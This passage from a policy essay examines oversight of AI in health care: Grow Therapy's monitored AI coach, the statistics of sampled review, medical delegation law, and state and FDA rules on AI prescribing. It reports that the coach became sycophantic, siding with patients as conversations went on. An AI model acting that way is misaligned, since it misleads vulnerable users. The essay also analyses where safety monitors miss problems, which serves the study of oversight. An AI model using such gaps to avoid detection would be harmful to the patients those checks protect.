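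Full review could make patients less safe overall if it led a service to neglect other safeguards or took clinicians away from sicker patients. Otherwise, it is better to improve review than to reduce it. A service can keep review sessions short and have doctors record their own judgement before they see the software's. It can also plant cases with known errors, as airports do when they project fake weapons onto luggage X-rays. Planted cases give reviewers more errors to find and let the service measure what share of mistakes they catch.

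### Grow Therapy's coach

Grow Therapy, which connects patients with more than 25,000 mental health clinicians, decided not to have a person check each message from its AI coach. Patients use the coach between therapy sessions to reflect and practise skills. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company oversaw 352,649 conversations over about ten months.

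They call the usual safeguard, in which a person reviews every output, human-in-the-loop oversight. They propose human-on-the-loop oversight instead, in which people monitor the system's overall performance and closely review only the outputs that software flags or that they sample themselves. They argue that full review would delay every reply and that people are bad at watching for rare events, citing Mackworth's work for the second point.

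The company bars the coach from diagnosing, recommending medication, guiding patients through traumatic memories or handling a crisis. The coach refers such requests to the patient's therapist. Before releasing a new version, the company tests it in simulated conversations. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals that he has been taking more of his medication than prescribed. This is a harder and more realistic test than the single messages in the psychiatric triage study, because the danger emerges over several turns. A second language model scores the results, and clinicians check some of its scores.

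During real conversations, a separate safety model screens every message while the coach prepares its answer. It checks for suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, domestic violence and medical emergencies. For lesser concerns, the system asks the patient whether they are safe and suggests help. For serious ones, it pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line number and alerts the patient's therapist, who decides whether the patient can use the coach again.

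This is much closer to a handover than ChatGPT Health's crisis banner is, because the alert goes to a named professional who already knows the patient. But the therapist still has to see the alert, and Scult and colleagues give no figures on how long therapists take to respond. A patient who writes at two in the morning may have only the crisis line until the therapist wakes up.

After each conversation, another model scores its quality. Psychologists and social workers then read a selection, giving priority to conversations with a safety alert. They read low-scoring and unusually long conversations more often, and add a random sample of unflagged ones.

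The reviewers found faults that the software alone might not have revealed. The safety model was sending people with symptoms of panic to crisis services, so the company changed the model's thresholds. The coach tended to take the patient's side in conversations about family or friends, increasingly as the conversation went on. The company reduced how much of the earlier conversation the coach could draw on, and the coach's scores for flattery improved. A doctor approving one reply at a time could easily have missed this second fault, since each reply may look kind and reasonable on its own.

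Reviewers confirmed problems about four times as often in conversations that the scoring model had flagged as in those it hadn't. This shows that the flags help clinicians use their time well. It doesn't show how many of the problems the flags found. That depends on the share of conversations flagged, which Scult and colleagues don't report. If the model flags a share f, the share of all problems that fall in the flagged group is

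4f / (1 + 3f)

| Conversations flagged | Problems in the flagged group | Problems outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 83% |
| 10% | 31% | 69% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |

So if the model flagged one conversation in ten, more than two thirds of the problems would be in conversations it did not flag. The fourfold figure may also be too high. Scult and colleagues don't say whether reviewers could see a conversation's score, and reviewers who saw a low score might be more likely to find fault.

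Those problems also concern general quality, such as a coach that flatters or gives blunt advice. The paper doesn't report how many patients in danger the safety model missed, which would be the most important number for safety. It says that changing the thresholds for panic did not weaken the detection of real emergencies, but gives no data. It also doesn't compare patients who used the coach with patients who didn't. In 62% of conversations the patient's language became more positive or hopeful by the end, but a model made that judgement, and people about to say goodbye may sound more cheerful anyway.

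A second model helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the coach and the safety model each missed 10% of hints like Mrs Banda's remark about her children, and their mistakes were independent, only 1% of hints would be missed by both. If the same indirect wording misled both models, both could miss the same 10%. The company keeps the two models separate, but separate language models can share weaknesses. In the psychiatric triage study, the chatbots all erred towards the same, less urgent category.

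Three of the five authors work for the company, one advises it, and one works with it on research. They know the system better than an outsider could, and they acknowledge some of its faults. But they have an interest in persuading therapists and regulators that reviewing a selection is enough.

Having people read every conversation afterwards may also be less impractical than they suggest. At five minutes each, reading all 352,649 conversations would take about 29,000 hours, or the work of 17 full-time reviewers over ten months. That would be expensive, but a company of this size could consider it. The safety model would still be necessary, because reviewers would get tired and miss things, and they would read the conversations too late to help in an emergency.

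An easier step would be to publish the results of the random sample. If clinicians read 1,000 unflagged conversations and found no patient in danger, the rate of missed cases could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 1,050 of the conversations the company has handled. To bring that upper limit below about 35, clinicians would have to read 30,000 unflagged conversations without finding a patient in danger, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes each.

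## Who answers for the care when AI delivers it

When doctors review only a sample of an AI system's decisions, most patients receive care that no clinician has checked. Somebody must still answer for it if a patient is harmed. The law on this developed for cases where one person delegates work to another, and it depends on the person who takes on the work having duties of their own.

### How people delegate to people

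Scope-of-practice rules set out which tasks each licensed profession may perform and which it may delegate. A professional who delegates must choose and supervise the other person well. The Nursing and Midwifery Council's code requires British nurses to delegate only what the other person is competent to do, make sure that person has adequate supervision, and confirm that the result meets the required standard. The General Medical Council holds doctors answerable for the decision to delegate, but not for everything the other person then does.

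The worker has to recognise the limits of their own competence and ask for help or refuse. In an English case, *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, a junior doctor put a monitoring line into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, which made the oxygen readings misleading. He asked a more senior doctor to check it, and the senior doctor missed the mistake. In 1986 the Court of Appeal held that inexperience was no excuse, but that the junior had met his duty by asking. It found the senior doctor negligent, and the health authority had to answer for him as his employer. (The House of Lords later ordered a new trial on whether the mistake had caused the baby's blindness.)

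Alongside lawsuits, which compensate injured patients, professional discipline protects future ones. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes, May 21, 2026* (2026) show how closely a licensing board can follow one clinician. A supervisor told the board how often he met a clinician on probation, which charts he reviewed and what reports he wrote. At the same meeting, the board backed the suspension of a doctor who had not complied with his probation terms. A lay health worker has no licence to lose, so more of the responsibility falls on the supervisor and the employer.

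### Physician associates in England

Physician associates train for about two years after a first degree, usually in science, and work under doctors. The NHS in England took on thousands of them without national rules on what they could do or how closely doctors should supervise them.

In 2022 Emily Chesterton, aged 30, died of a blood clot in her lungs after seeing a physician associate twice at her GP practice. She thought she had seen a doctor. A coroner found that the associate should have sent her to an emergency department at the second appointment, and that doing so would probably have saved her life.

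The government asked Gillian Leng, a doctor and former head of the body that writes NHS clinical guidelines, to review the role. In July 2025, she reported that hospitals and practices had used associates to fill posts designed for doctors and relied on other medical staff to provide the expertise the associates lacked. Research on their safety was too limited to settle the argument, and she saw no convincing case for either abolishing the role or keeping it unchanged. Most of the safety concerns raised were about diagnosing and starting treatment for patients with new, undiagnosed symptoms.

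Leng recommended that associates see such patients only under clear national protocols, and that new associates work in hospitals for two years before moving to general practice. She also wanted each associate to have a named doctor as line manager, and that doctor to have training and extra time for supervision. A supervisor without the extra time has little chance to prevent mistakes and mainly takes the blame for them afterwards.

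Her concern about new symptoms applies at least as strongly to chatbots, since people often consult them before they have a diagnosis. Renewing a prescription for a condition a doctor has already diagnosed is closer to the work she thought suitable for associates.

### A delegate that holds no licence

A company can program software to stop at a limit and pass the case on, which covers part of the worker's duty to refuse. But the software has no career or savings to lose, so the threat of discipline cannot make it more careful. The people who build the software, buy it or sign for what it does have to face that threat instead. One advantage of software is that an ordered correction reaches every copy, as it did with NHS 111's questions, whereas suspending one careless doctor does nothing about other careless doctors.

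Most American laws on medical practice and pharmacy assume that a licensed human writes each prescription, according to *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, by the law firm Quarles. The firm says this leaves pharmacists in a difficult position, because they share responsibility for dispensing prescriptions safely and it is unclear what that requires when software in another state made the decision.

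Since January 2026, Oregon has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title. Washington's medical commission is drafting a policy that only human beings can hold a licence, according to the Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026). These rules stop software from being presented as a nurse or doctor, but they do not establish who is liable when it gives bad advice.

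Doctors normally answer for the prescriptions they sign, but courts have not decided whether the company behind an AI prescriber has the same responsibility. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that this was "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

### Illinois and Nevada

Two states have restricted AI in mental health care. The Illinois law, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, as long as they keep "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use". They may not let AI "make independent therapeutic decisions" or "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication". AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it.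 Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

This gives a patient a clear person to hold responsible. But the law also forbids professionals to let AI "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, that could stop a therapist from using software that screens messages for suicidal thoughts, as Grow Therapy's safety model does. The law also exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so someone in Illinois can probably still confide in a general chatbot with no professional involved.

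Nevada's law, in force since July 2025, puts more of the duty on companies. They may not claim that an AI system can provide "professional mental or behavioral health care", or offer one programmed to do work that would count as such care if a person did it. The maximum penalty is $15,000 per violation. Professionals may use AI for administrative tasks, such as scheduling and notes, but must check what it produces. The legislature could revise the law at its next regular session, in 2027.

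### Utah's waiver

Utah has taken the opposite approach with Doctronic's prescription renewals. The agreement published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lets the company use its AI to "authorize the renewal of a Utah resident's verified prescription". The state's licensing division promises not to treat this as unlawful conduct as long as the company keeps to the agreement.

Each renewal can still carry a doctor's name, but the division also promises not to discipline a clinician who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. A patient who sees a doctor's name on the label could reasonably think that this doctor answers to the licensing board for the renewal, even though the state has agreed not to enforce this when the doctor never looked at it. The waiver is fair to the doctor, who should not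 lose a licence over a decision made by someone else's software, but it leaves no clinician facing discipline for that decision. A doctor who reviews a renewal has arguably done more than serve as the named prescriber and may fall outside the waiver.

Under the waiver, harmed patients keep all their legal remedies, including the right to sue Doctronic, which is "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating its service. The company must also cover any claims against the state offices that approved the pilot. It told Marketplace that it has a malpractice policy for its AI, the first of its kind. The policy makes an injured patient more likely to be paid, but the patient must first prove that the renewal was at fault.

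The agreement exempts the AI system from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Doctronic has promised to log every decision point for review. Those logs could be better evidence than a doctor's brief note, but a patient might need a lawyer to get them.

### The Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, while the states license health workers. Since 2016, federal law has exempted certain software that advises health professionals from device regulation, provided that they can review the basis for its advice and need not "rely primarily" on it. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance for some of these tools. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly, and its rationale doesn't apply to software that acts alone, because no professional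 is there to review the basis for what it does.

Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate. Some experts think it falls under the FDA's authority, and the executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

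The agency may become stricter. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI that would weigh how autonomous a tool is and how likely it is to make mistakes, with most attention to tools that take clinical action (Horowitz, 2026, *States are writing their own playbook*). A system that sends prescriptions to a pharmacy by itself should be a high priority under that approach. But the paper is not binding, and a health lawyer told Horowitz that it was too early to know what the rules would be.

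| | What AI may do | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, therapy | Support a licensed professional, without talking to clients therapeutically | The professional; anyone offering unlicensed therapy can be fined |
| Nevada, mental health care | Administrative tasks for professionals | The company, if it offers AI as care; the professional, for checking the AI's work |
| Utah, Doctronic pilot | Renew listed prescriptions | The company, in court; the state has waived discipline of a doctor who is only the named prescriber |
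| FDA | Advise professionals without review by the agency, if the tool meets the exemption | The professional who uses exempt advice; the manufacturer, if the software counts as a device |

State legislators introduced over 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July, according to Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026). Perrone reports that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have proposed licensing AI medical services. A bill in Congress would let AI qualify as a prescriber if both the state and the FDA approved, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025).

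### The dispute in Utah

Doctronic promised in its agreement to share performance results with the state medical board. Board members learned of the pilot only after it had started in January. Alan Smith, who chairs the board but was speaking for himself, told Perrone that the state had presented the pilot as already under way and given members no say in it.

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. They argued in a letter that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment, because doses may need adjusting and new side effects or interactions may have appeared. Without one, they wrote, patients could stay on outdated treatment "for months or years". They also objected that the state had not consulted them, and accused it of letting "AI or other financial motivations"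 override patient safety.

The state refused the next day. In a reply published by the Utah Department of Commerce, officials said the pilot already met the standard of care because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. They denied any financial interest and said several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. They reminded the board that it was advisory, and complained that its members had sidestepped the state's open meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting.

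The point about physician review is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension because, according to Tanner, a practitioner still had to authorise every request in November. It is a weaker answer to the board's main worry, because the plan's later phases remove that review. The board offered no evidence that the pilot had harmed anyone, and ordinary clinics often renew prescriptions without the full reassessment it called essential.

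In May the board dealt with the procedural complaint by unanimously ratifying the letter in a public meeting, and it voted to meet the AI office. When the two met in June, a representative of the Federation of State Medical Boards said that the federation had guidance on AI as a tool to assist clinicians but none on autonomous systems. One member reminded colleagues that they had started discussing how to use AI in this way before anyone had decided whether to do so.

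The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes, June 18, 2026* (2026) record a proposal for a joint working group with the AI office and a request for the names of people who wanted to join. According to the slides *AI in Clinical Medicine*, the group would review the scope of proposed AI systems and the evidence on their competence and oversight, then make recommendations to the board. Doctors would have a regular part in the vetting but no veto, since the board itself has none.

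Outside groups sided with the board. A week after the meeting, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. In a July letter published by Public Citizen (2026), 11 organisations asked the federation to have state boards oppose AI renewals until someone had reviewed their legality and safety.

### Supervising AI like a nurse practitioner

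One proposal is to extend the rules for advanced practice clinicians, such as nurse practitioners and physician assistants, to AI. In many American states, these clinicians diagnose and prescribe under a written agreement with a doctor that limits their work and specifies when they must consult the doctor. The State of Utah has asked the board to help assess long-term models that include "collaborative practice", in which AI would work under a physician's oversight. Another model would license the AI itself after an FDA evaluation and a "digital residency" monitored by the state.

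Both models would restore oversight that a simple waiver does not guarantee. A supervision agreement would set the scope limits and name a doctor, whom a licensing board could discipline for poor supervision. A licence would require the software to pass a competence check before treating patients alone, but nobody has agreed on the pass mark. Tanner reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for software that detects sepsis, and said, "We don't know the answer to these questions."

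The most serious problem with the supervision model is volume. In Texas, a doctor may generally delegate prescribing to no more than the equivalent of seven full-time nurse practitioners or physician assistants. If each of them sees 20 patients a day, the doctor supervises about 3,000 visits a month. One AI system could handle many times that number, and Doctronic's co-founder imagines doctors managing thousands more patients than they can now.

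A supervising doctor with 40 hours a month to review AI decisions can read 1,200 of them if she spends two minutes on each. The table assumes that one decision in 1,000 contains a serious error and that the doctor recognises every error she reads.

| AI decisions a month | Share the doctor can read | Serious errors nobody reads |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 0 |
| 3,000 | 40% | About 2 |
| 10,000 | 12% | About 9 |
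| 100,000 | 1.2% | About 99 |

At 100,000 decisions a month, the supervising doctor would be liable for about 99 serious errors that she had no chance of catching. A sensible doctor would refuse the job. One who accepted, perhaps for a good fee, would be providing a signature and insurance cover more than supervision.

The second row shows that doctors who supervise people can't read everything either. They can accept this because a nurse practitioner has years of training, a licence she could lose and a personal duty to stop and ask. If she makes a mistake, a patient can sue her as well as the doctor. A patient can't sue software, so the supervision model works only if someone else is liable alongside the doctor.

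Supporters of shared liability would hold both the developer and the institution liable, which would match responsibility to control. The developer can change the model, and the hospital or clinic decides how many patients the software handles and how many reviewers to pay for. The doctor controls only her own reviews, and should answer for those and for speaking up if there are too many. Patients could sue whichever of the three was at fault, and contracts could divide the cost in advance, as Doctronic's promise to cover claims against the state already does. Europe is moving in this direction with a 2024 European Union directive that makes developers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of negligence. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

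Shared liability is fairer to the doctor, but it doesn't ensure that anyone reads the unread decisions. Whether it pushes companies to read more depends on how often injured patients sue. A study of New York hospitals published in 1991 found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence made a malpractice claim. If reading 10,000 decisions takes 333 hours at $150 an hour, it costs about $50,000. If that prevents ten injuries, and one injured patient in 50 would have sued, the company avoids an average of 0.2 claims, so the reading pays for itself only if a claim costs more than $250,000. These prices are invented. Patients are even less likely to sue over a renewal that should have been refused, because most would never learn that it caused their injury.

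A regulator could limit how many AI decisions one doctor may supervise, as Texas limits how many people one doctor may supervise. The limit should depend on how much time the doctor has. If the rules required her to read a tenth of all decisions, the doctor in the example could supervise 12,000 a month, and a company that wanted to handle 100,000 would need nine such doctors. The company could qualify for a lower reading requirement for low-risk drugs by showing good results on planted errors. The cap would give the named doctor a manageable workload, but it would also make AI care more expensive, and some patients who can't get an appointment would wait longer for it.
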